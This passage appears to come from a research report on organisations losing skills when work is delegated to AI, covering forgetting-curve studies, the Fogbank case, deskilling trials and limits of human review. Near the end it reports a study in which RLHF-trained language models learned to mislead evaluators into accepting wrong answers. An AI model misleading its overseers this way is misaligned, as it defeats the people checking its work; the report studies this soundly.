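λ (lambda) is the share of its knowledge that the yard keeps from one month to the next. At 1, the yard forgets nothing, and at 0.9, it loses a tenth of its knowledge every month unless new work replaces it. They found that knowledge faded quickly. In *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, the blogger kingcnut cites a summary by the physicist César Hidalgo that puts the loss at 15 to 25 percent a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped building would have 3 to 14 percent of its knowledge left after a year.

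Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, returned to the same shipyards with new data from the National Archives. He found much less forgetting and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's estimate as 3 to 6 percent a month. Even at those rates, a yard would lose 31 to 52 percent of its knowledge in a year, but in his own summary Thompson is more doubtful that there was any loss.

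One reason for the disagreement is that yards sometimes changed the type of ship they built. A yard needs more hours for the first few ships of an unfamiliar type. If the data treat all ships alike, those extra hours can look like forgetting, even if the yard could still build the old type as well as ever. Thompson's data let him adjust for the mix of ships. His earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), showed that new equipment explained a good part of the improvement others had credited to experience, so the original figures may have overstated the learning as well as the forgetting.

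### A dispute over aircraft

Aircraft production gave economists a better chance to observe forgetting, because output fell and later rose again. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard studied Lockheed's production of about 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners. Labour per plane fell steeply at first. Orders then dropped in the mid-1970s, and each plane began to take more labour, which learning alone cannot explain. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 39 percent of its production experience each year. He also found that experience with the earlier versions carried over only partly to a later, shorter one.

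Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that simpler explanations fit at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the MD-80 airliner's costs at its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, in the 1980s, so they knew what else could go wrong on a production line. According to Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, they added parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft to the usual model. Grounded aircraft matter because an airline with a broken plane may demand parts from an unfinished one. The model then followed the MD-80's costs closely with little role for forgetting, even when costs rose as production sped up.

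Kleiner and colleagues also looked at strikes at both companies. Costs rose slightly just before and after a strike, then soon returned to normal. They take this as a sign that individual workers forgot a little but the organization did not. During a strike, however, supervisors and managers took the workers' places on the line. So the test shows that a factory can survive an interruption when experienced people stay in practice, and long-term delegation removes that condition. A strike is also short compared with the years in which Lockheed built few planes.

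Their challenge to Benkard's case is weaker than their MD-80 result because they had no data on parts shortages at Lockheed and used a substitute measure. Still, the L-1011's extra hours probably had more than one cause, and 39 percent looks like an upper estimate. In *The Persistence of Learning and Acquisition Strategies*, Watkins also re-examined data on weapons for land forces and could not confirm that knowledge faded.

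### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the difference is statistical. While output keeps growing, most of a factory's experience is recent, so it is hard to tell whether old experience has faded or the factory learns less from each additional unit. The estimates therefore depend heavily on which other factors the researcher includes, such as new equipment or missing parts.

Organizations probably forget at different rates partly because they store knowledge in different places. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, studied 36 pizza shops and estimated that a shop would lose roughly half its knowledge in a month. Staff in such shops come and go quickly. An aircraft factory keeps some of its knowledge in drawings and special tools, which stay behind when workers leave.

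*On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) uses records of ambulance crews to separate the effects of disuse and turnover. Both reduced performance, but losing experienced staff mattered about twice as much as skills fading among those who stayed. If the same is true of office work, refresher exercises will help less than keeping senior people and replacing them in time. But the ratio could easily be different for work such as deciding claims.

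The word "knowledge" can also make these losses sound worse than they are. Suppose that each doubling of experience cuts the labour needed per ship by 20 percent, a common pattern in manufacturing. A yard that loses half its experience then needs 25 percent more labour per ship, which is expensive, but it can still build ships. The studies measure efficiency, whereas the operate test is about whether an organization can do the work at all. An organization might lose one essential skill while its measured efficiency falls only slightly.

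The 20 percent annual loss in the worked example is well within this range of about zero to nearly everything. None of these studies measured an organization whose output continued while a machine did the work. Staff there might forget more slowly than idle shipbuilders because they still see the product every day, or they might eventually lose more because nothing prompts them to practise.

Sahoo (2026) puts much firmer numbers on the same idea in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, which models institutions that delegate decisions to AI and places the point of no return 15 to 20 years away. The model's equation for capacity has a term for loss but none for learning, so capacity can never rise, whatever the rates. The support for the rates is also poor. Sahoo cites an article titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* for the effect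 of disuse. For the effect of delegation, Sahoo cites a 1989 book as having tracked the privatization of British prisons, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992.

### The lost recipe for Fogbank

The US nuclear weapons programme lost the knowledge of how to make a material it needed for its warheads. The material, code-named Fogbank, is classified and is used in several warheads, including the submarine-launched W76. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it from 1975 to 1989 and then stopped. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the warheads, began planning to refurbish the W76 and needed a new supply.

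By then the agency no longer knew how to make it. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff with the relevant expertise had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office. The agency had recognized the danger early and planned to build a new production facility soon enough to leave time for relearning, practise in a small pilot plant, and develop a substitute material as a precaution. The auditors found that it carried out these plans poorly. The new facility opened late, and the staff then ran into one technical problem after another.

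*Fogbank* (2009), an article in a journal published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes how engineers reconstructed the old process for making a material called Fogbank, but the material did not come out right. They eventually traced the fault to an ingredient that had contained an impurity in the original process. Modern cleaning removed the impurity, which was essential, although the people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that it mattered.

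The agency spent $69 million fixing the production problems, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. The agency did recover the capacity, and its engineers now understood the material better than their predecessors had. But the work was a high priority for a rich government that still had some records to work from, and an ordinary department could not count on the same money or patience.

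Better record-keeping would have helped, but it could not have solved the whole problem, because part of the recipe depended on the supply of ingredients in a way nobody knew about. A plant that had stayed open might also have produced a bad batch when the cleaning process changed, but its staff could have compared that batch with last month's good one and consulted colleagues who knew how the work normally went.

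We can't calculate a yearly rate of forgetting from the Fogbank case. Nobody tested the agency's ability to make the material between 1989 and 2000, so we can't tell whether that ability disappeared gradually or when a few particular people retired. The case also differs from delegating to AI, because the agency had stopped making Fogbank altogether, whereas an organization that delegates still receives the product.

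### The accountants who lost their software

There is very little evidence about what happens when an organization switches off a system that has been doing its staff's thinking. From 2014 to 2017, Amazon developed a tool to rate job applicants, which it then abandoned because it was biased against women. *AI Debris* points out that no independent account shows how exposure to the tool's ratings affected the recruiters' judgment. One of the few detailed studies of removing such a system concerns an accounting firm.

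Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues described the firm in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and again in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The firm used software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as vehicles and machinery, which a company owns and uses for years. An accountant has to spread the cost of each asset over its useful life and correct the books when the company sells or scraps it. For a €50,000 machine expected to be used for ten years, the simplest method records a cost of €5,000 a year. The software automated this work, and over the years the accountants came to rely on it.

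When the firm stopped using the software, the accountants discovered that they no longer understood the task well enough to do it themselves, even though they had been responsible for the accounts the whole time. Neither the staff nor their managers had noticed the loss building up over years, because the software kept producing the results clients needed.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute the loss to feedback loops. Reliable software makes people complacent, so they stop following what the software is doing, keeping up their own skills, and checking the results properly. As their skills decline, doing the task by hand becomes harder, so they rely on the software even more. Complacency also affects the whole organization, because managers who see good results have little reason to spend time on training.

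The simple model leaves out these loops. It fixes the delegated share of work at 80 percent, but in the firm, weaker skills encouraged more reliance. An organization that intends to keep a fifth of its work for people may see that share shrink, because the staff meant to do it increasingly prefer to let the machine help. Capacity would then fall further than the model predicts, even with the same rate of forgetting.

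The study covers only one firm, which the researchers chose because its skills had eroded, so it can't show how often this happens. They relied largely on people's recollections and had no tests of the accountants' skills from before the software arrived, so they could explain the loss but not measure its speed. Newer staff may never have had the skills, in which case the organization lost them through turnover rather than because individuals forgot them.

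The accountants were also much better placed to recover than the engineers at Oak Ridge. Textbooks explain how to account for a machine, and thousands of people outside the firm know how to do it, so the staff could relearn the work once they knew they had to. They discovered this only because the firm removed the software. If it had kept the software, they might have gone on signing accounts they could not have prepared themselves.

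## What does working with AI do to the skills of staff and trainees?

The accountants lost their skill while their software was working well, much as an older argument about automation would have predicted. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at industrial plants and aircraft where computers did the routine work and a human operator stepped in when something went wrong. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they can't. Those tasks include emergencies, which are harder than normal operation, so the operator needs more skill than before but gets less practice.

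Skilled operators can move a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while novices overshoot and have to correct themselves. Bainbridge warned that an expert who only watches a screen will eventually perform like a novice. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who suddenly has to take over from an automated system has no time to do so.

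Bainbridge also saw a problem with the next generation of operators. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, which were "riding on their skills", but their successors would never have run a plant by hand. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice.

Her paper was an argument based on earlier research, and a benefits office usually has more time to react than a chemical plant. But researchers can test her prediction that people who work with automation for a while and then lose it will do worse than they did before, or worse than people who never had it.

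### Doctors with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied what happened at four Polish centres that introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of clinicians losing skill apart from this study.

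The 19 doctors had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Lenharo (2026) explains in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that the AI was available only on some days, so the researchers could examine how the doctors did without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

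The researchers did not assign the AI at random, however, and they compared only two short periods. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for factors they had recorded.

A Norwegian trial had a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory test.

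The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 percent of examinations before they used the AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no sign that the less experienced group had ended up better or worse than it started.

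The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp could have been from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher after the AI than before. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma were between 11 and 47 percent lower. A drop in the odds of 15 or 20 percent would fit both ranges. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest polyps, where AI may help most. AI never improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may have paid little attention to it and never come to rely on it.

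The studies also differ in timing, since the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss might fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish study is more useful for judging whether an organization can operate through an outage, when staff are still used to having help, and the Norwegian study is more useful for judging whether it could take the work back permanently.

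Neither study settles what happens to trainees. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did their final examinations about 17 months after their first, and doctors at that stage often improve with practice, so a flat result could hide slower learning. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who trained without it, but they compared only six doctors.

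### Programmers learning a new tool

Randomized experiments avoid most of these problems, though they are usually much shorter. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once, and had them learn it. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises, and half could ask an AI assistant that could write the correct code for both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

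Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work, reports that the programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. AI did not save a statistically significant amount of time on average, but everyone who had it finished, while four of the 26 programmers without it did not.

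More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although press accounts often describe them as juniors. The programmers without AI scored higher at every level of experience. So the trial measured how well people learned something new, which experienced staff also have to do, but not whether they forgot what they already knew.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI users by what they did:

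| How the programmer used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted in code written by the AI | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
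| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Got code from the AI, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. Each group had only two to seven people, so the scores are only a rough guide. Still, the programmers who relied on AI to fix errors were the slowest and learned the least, so sacrificing learning does not always make the work faster.

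Because the quiz came straight after the two short exercises, the trial can't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a month of using the library. The AI users also didn't work with agents that write a whole program from one instruction. Shen and Tamkin expect such agents to harm learning more, because the user doesn't have to think about what to ask.

In early trials on one recruiting platform, 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. An office that tells trainees to do some work unaided may have the same problem.

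### Better practice, worse exams

The largest of these experiments took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) divided nearly 1,000 mathematics students into three groups. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the third with an AI tutor instructed to protect learning. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 percent of the term's material, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

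During practice, students' grades were 48 percent higher with the chatbot and 127 percent higher with the tutor than without AI. But when the students later worked without AI, those who had used the chatbot got grades 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as the group without AI, so the tutor avoided most of the harm but produced no clear gain in what students could do alone.

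This is stronger evidence than the habits the programmers chose for themselves, because the researchers decided who got which tool. It suggests that a tool's design can prevent a loss of skill. But teenagers practising for an exam and adults whose pay and reputation depend on their work have different reasons to cut corners, and the models of 2023 made many more mistakes than today's.

More accurate AI does not remove the problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults. In the first, some participants had an assistant for fraction problems that already held the correct answers. The researchers removed it without warning after 12 problems. Those participants then solved 57 percent of the last three problems, compared with 74 percent among people who had worked alone throughout,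 and also skipped more problems.

Some of that gap came from a design flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved almost nothing during practice, but AI helped weak participants solve enough to avoid exclusion, so more of them remained in the AI group. A second experiment with 667 people tested everyone before introducing the AI. The gap shrank to 71 percent against 77 percent, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. An experiment on reading comprehension also found worse results after the AI was removed.

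The AI users probably did worse because they had missed some practice and no longer felt like making the effort, especially since there was no penalty for wrong answers. Fifteen minutes is far too short for adults to forget fractions. Liu and colleagues found the worst results among the 61 percent who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as those who had worked alone. As in the programming trial, people chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect existing differences between the groups.

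### What customer-service agents kept

Using AI at work sometimes leaves people better able to work without it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as a company introduced an AI assistant. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) compares their study with the school trial. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, drawing on the conversations of the company's best agents. Agents could send, change or ignore each suggestion.

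Agents resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour with the AI. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent, while the most skilled did not get faster and scored slightly worse on some measures of quality. New agents who had the AI from the start were resolving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

The assistant occasionally broke down for a few minutes to a few hours, and agents' performance during these outages showed that they had learned from using it. If the AI failed a month after an agent started using it, the agent handled chats only about as quickly as before the AI arrived. After three months, agents were faster than before even during an outage. Agents who had followed many of the AI's suggestions early on showed this improvement, but those who had ignored most of them did not.

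The evidence from outages is weaker than the evidence for the overall gain in productivity. Outages were rare and did not happen at random. Chats shortened by 15 to 25 percent during outages, compared with 10 to 15 percent when the AI was working. It is hard to see why agents would be quicker without help, so the outages probably coincided with a different mix of questions. The data on these chats also covered only their length, not whether the customer's problem was solved, and an agent can end a chat quickly without solving anything. Overall, though, the AI had not lowered the success rate.

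The result still matters, even though it comes from scripted work. These agents answered questions about payroll, taxes and account access, and many had previously had only a short coaching session each week. The AI gave them specific advice during live conversations. A workplace with good coaching might have gained less.

The company's best agents followed more of the AI assistant's suggestions over time, although it made them no faster. The assistant learns from their conversations, so it could run short of good new examples if they stop writing their own replies. The researchers saw no sign of this during their study.

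*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar split in a large randomized experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Customer ratings rose most for the agents who had started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who had started with the highest. The paper leaves the long-run effect on skill to future research. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an "exoskeleton" because consultants without technical training could do data analysis with it but not after it was taken away.

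### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is the quality of the help. *Verified, not generated* (2026) points out that AI tends to help weaker workers most where it carries expertise they lack or where its answers are reliably good, but does harm where users must decide which answers to accept. For example, when Kenyan business owners got open-ended advice from AI, the stronger businesses improved and the weaker ones did worse.

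This explains how well people perform with AI better than it explains how much skill they keep. In the fraction experiments, the assistant had every correct answer, and people still did worse afterwards. Learning seems to depend more on how people use the help, particularly whether they still attempt the task, find out how they did, and see the reasoning behind the answer.

Programmers who fixed their own errors were attempting the task themselves, unlike those who pasted in code. The same difference may explain the Polish result, since doctors who wait for AI to mark polyps are no longer practising the search. Pedersen and colleagues mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps.

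Customer-service agents may have learned from text they hadn't written because they got quick feedback. An agent who sent a suggested reply saw within a minute whether it had calmed the customer or solved the problem. That would also explain why the studies seem to contradict each other, with the agents who accepted the most suggestions learning the most and the programmers who accepted the most code learning little. The code worked, so the programmers had no reason to look at it again.

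**Seeing the AI's reasoning** appears to help people learn when feedback is slow or missing. The programmers who asked for explanations did well on the quiz even when the AI had written their code. But the customer-service agents improved from suggested replies alone, so explanations are probably not essential when feedback is quick.

These mechanisms fit the studies but remain unproven because, as Tsipursky notes, the studies did not vary them separately. The school trial came closest by assigning students to a chatbot or a tutor, but the two differed in several ways. A researcher could give one group of trainees the AI's answer only after they had written their own, give another group the answer with an explanation, and then test both groups without AI months later.

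Work in a benefits office lacks most of what helped the customer-service agents. An examiner who signs an AI draft has not worked out the decision themselves, and learns that it was wrong only if the claimant appeals, often months later. The draft may give reasons, but the examiner can sign it without studying them. An office could change this fairly easily by having examiners record their own decision before seeing the draft, although it would save less time than it had hoped.

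### How junior work pays for training

The Next Web's article *Never-skilling* distinguishes experts who lose their skills from novices who never develop them. Novices are harder to help because they have no old skills to refresh. They also need someone to employ them while they learn, and AI may give employers less reason to do so.

Junior staff have traditionally done useful but undemanding work in exchange for training. A young lawyer searches documents, and a new examiner decides simple claims. The employer gets this work for less than an expert would charge, and its experts spend time teaching. Garicano and Rayo analysed this bargain in *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2017), before generative AI existed.

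In their model, an expert who teaches everything on the first day will lose the trainee, who can now earn an expert's income elsewhere. An expert who teaches very slowly keeps the trainee but gets little work out of them. Suppose a fully trained person produces 1 unit a year, the interest rate is *r* and training lasts *T* years. The most the expert can have taught by time *t* without the trainee preferring to leave is enough to produce

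x(t) = e^(−r(T − t))

In the simplest version, the expert keeps everything the trainee produces until the training ends. Added up over the whole period and discounted to its value on the first day, this comes to

T × e^(−rT)

which is largest when T = 1/r. The trainee then starts out able to produce 1/e, or about 37 percent, of an expert's output. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the training lasts ten years. Real trainees earn a wage and real employers rarely calculate this way, but the model shows why training is gradual and why the expert needs the trainee's early work to be worth something.

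A small extension shows how AI could push in both directions. Let *a* be the value of the work that AI can do almost for free and *y* the value of what an expert produces with AI's help. If employers pay people only for what they add beyond AI, the expert's gain from training someone becomes

(y − a) ÷ (r × e)

Automating junior work doesn't have to end training, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that an expert produces $100,000 a year, that the interest rate is 10 percent and that teaching one trainee uses up $250,000 of experts' time. Without AI, the trainee's work is worth $368,000, so training pays. If AI can do the first $45,000 of that work each year, the value of training falls to $202,000 and it no longer pays. But if AI also raises an expert's output to $150,000 a year, the value rises to $386,000 and training pays again. A lot depends on whether AI widens or narrows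 the gap between what it can do alone and what an expert can do with it.

Garicano and Rayo have since applied their theory to AI in *Training in the Age of AI*. Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models the whole economy instead of a single employer. In the model, juniors pick up tacit knowledge by working beside seniors. Automation lets seniors do more by themselves, which raises output now, but they take on fewer juniors, so the next generation knows less. Ide finds that firms automate more entry-level work than is good for society, because much of the benefit from training someone goes to later employers and to the juniors that person later teaches.

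A public office faces the same calculation in its budget, even though it doesn't sell its trainees' work. While new examiners decide simple claims, their salaries pay for decisions as well as training. Once AI decides those claims, the salaries pay mostly for training, which is much easier to cut. A manager may also hope to hire experienced examiners from other offices, but that stops working if those offices also try to hire examiners instead of training them.

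### Fewer first jobs

Payroll records suggest that employers in some occupations have already cut back on beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

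Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

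Employers mostly did this by hiring fewer young people. Young workers already in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. The change is easy to miss inside an organization because nobody gets dismissed and total headcount may hardly move. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the workers in the data, so a fall in their hiring is consistent with most firms reporting that AI has not affected their headcount.

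Employment of young workers also varied with how people in an occupation use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to distinguish occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to the AI from those where they mainly work with it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over, but did not fall in the same way where they mainly work with the AI. In that second group, employment of workers over 40 tended to rise. This is roughly what the apprenticeship models predict.

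Researchers still dispute whether AI caused the decline, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their figures do not prove it. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already following different trends before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and leave out firms that opened or closed during the period.

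Differences in education pose the most serious challenge to the claim that AI has reduced young workers' employment. In a sample that goes back to 2018, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference halved to 9 points when comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates, and with further adjustments it was 8 points and could be due to chance. Something other than AI may therefore have reduced young graduates' employment. But AI is also best able to do the jobs that graduates hold, so adjusting for education could remove part of AI's effect.

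The evidence is weaker for another popular explanation, higher interest rates. The gap kept growing long after rates had peaked, and adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the result. The gap also remains after excluding technology firms and computer occupations. A general fall in hiring explains part of young people's difficulties, since those without a job depend on new openings, but it does not by itself explain why exposed occupations fared worse.

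In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect on earnings or hours when they linked surveys on chatbot use to official employment records in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Their data end before the large improvements in AI of 2025 and 2026, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones. AI probably accounts for some of the American decline, given how closely the decline follows age and type of AI use, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

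The payroll data record jobs, ages and pay but not skills, so even a proven fall in hiring would not show that skills had been lost. A graduate who fails to get a job at a large firm may learn the same trade at a small one, or later. An organization that hires fewer beginners but trains them better could end up with as many experts.

### Skilled people and capable organizations

Almost none of this research measures a whole organization, though the study of the accounting firm is an exception. The other studies test doctors, programmers, students and customer-service agents individually, and none examines whether a hospital or a company could keep going if its AI stopped.

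Adding up the results of individual skill tests doesn't show whether an organization will keep its capacity. Imagine a benefits office where all twenty-five strong examiners become 10 percent slower at deciding claims without AI. In a second office, the twenty-five keep their skills because they take every hard claim, but the office has stopped hiring trainees. Tests of individual skill would show a problem only in the first office. Fifteen years later, though, the first might still have its twenty-five strong examiners, while half of those in the second could have retired with nobody to replace them.

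The other large gap in the evidence is that most of it covers short periods. The experiments with students and programmers lasted from minutes to weeks, and the customer-service outages lasted hours at most. Only the Norwegian doctors went months without AI after getting used to it. Most people in these studies also used AI to help with a task they were still doing themselves, whereas organizations are now starting to hand whole tasks to agents. A new employee could spend years approving the agents' work without ever having done that work.

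## Can an institution check work it no longer knows how to do?

Many organizations treat a person's signature as their safeguard against AI mistakes, but someone can sign off on a claim without ever having decided one. The usual defence is that checking work is easier than doing it. A diner can tell that soup is too salty without knowing how to cook, and a sudoku that takes an hour to solve takes a minute to check. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022), who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that if evaluating work is easier than producing it, people can supervise AI systems that are better at the work than they are.

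If an institution can check work it no longer knows how to do, it could lose the ability to do a job and still pass the audit test. The assumption holds for some work but is badly wrong for other work, depending mostly on whether the checker has something reliable to compare the work with.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the best case for the argument that people can check work they couldn't do themselves. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October 2026, and a Lean version followed a day later. Anyone with a suitable computer can run the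 check, though very few people could have found the proof.

People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they wanted. In Lean's standard library, dividing a number by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 if the numbers are defined as non-negative whole numbers. These rules are convenient, but they can make a carelessly worded theorem true for a trivial reason, and the kernel will accept its proof. A mathematician therefore has to read the definitions, which is much less work than checking the proof.

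Parts of office work can also be checked mechanically. A computer can recalculate a payment or confirm that a claimant's dates of service match the official record. Checking whether the decision was right is harder.

### What is missing from the file

Suppose an AI draft denies a disability claim because the records show no treatment for the claimant's back before 2015. The draft cites the correct regulation and quotes the records accurately, so a reviewer who compares it with the file will find nothing wrong. But the claimant had seen a doctor for years at a clinic that has since closed, and nobody asked for its files. To catch the mistake, the reviewer has to notice the gap in the records, think of what might explain it and call someone. That is much of the work of deciding the claim, so the AI draft saves little time if it is checked properly.

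Other claims depend on judgment, and two good examiners may disagree about how far a person's pain limits their work. A reviewer can still check whether the reasons make sense, but language models are very good at writing plausible reasons. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train a model to win human approval. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training did not make the model better at the tasks, but it made evaluators more likely to accept wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 points on programming problems. Today's models make far fewer mistakes, but developers still train them partly on what evaluators approve of, and a busy examiner may have less than ten minutes to review a claim.

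### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output over other evidence. People may follow a machine's bad advice, or miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 percent of the events it failed to point out, while students without it noticed 97 percent of those events, though the instruments showed both groups the same information.

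People who know how to do the work are better at checking it, but even they can miss many errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent. An office that loses its experts would therefore probably lose its best reviewers too.

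Training in AI does not make people immune to its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent, while the doctors with sound advice scored 85 percent. All of the doctors had been trained, so the trial can't show whether the training helped.

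Better AI can make reviewers less careful. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) reports an experiment with 181 recruiters in which those with a more accurate AI judged applicants less accurately than those with a weaker one, because they put in less effort. Still, if AI gets 1 percent of claims wrong and staff get 10 percent wrong, claimants are better off with the AI even when the reviewer approves everything. But the office has no reliable way to know that the AI's error rate is 1 percent, or to notice if a new version raises it to 8 percent.

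Managers usually estimate error rates from a sample, and a weak reviewer can make the sample look reassuring. Suppose a share *p* of decisions is wrong and a reviewer spots a wrong one with probability *q*. The chance that a sample of *n* decisions looks perfect is

(1 − p × q)ⁿ

If 5 percent of an office's decisions are wrong, a reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors has a 6 percent chance of finding none in a sample of 60 decisions. With the catch rates from the mammogram experiment, that chance rises to 25 percent for the most experienced reviewers and 55 percent for the least experienced. On average, the least experienced would report an error rate of 1 percent instead of 5. Examiners may do better or worse than radiologists, but any office that relies on sampling needs to know what share of errors its reviewers miss.

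### Laws that require a human reviewer

Legislators have often responded to the risk of faulty algorithms by requiring human oversight. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made by an algorithm alone, some require that an official be free to overrule it, and some require that the official's involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence mostly contradicts this because people follow bad recommendations and overrule good ones.

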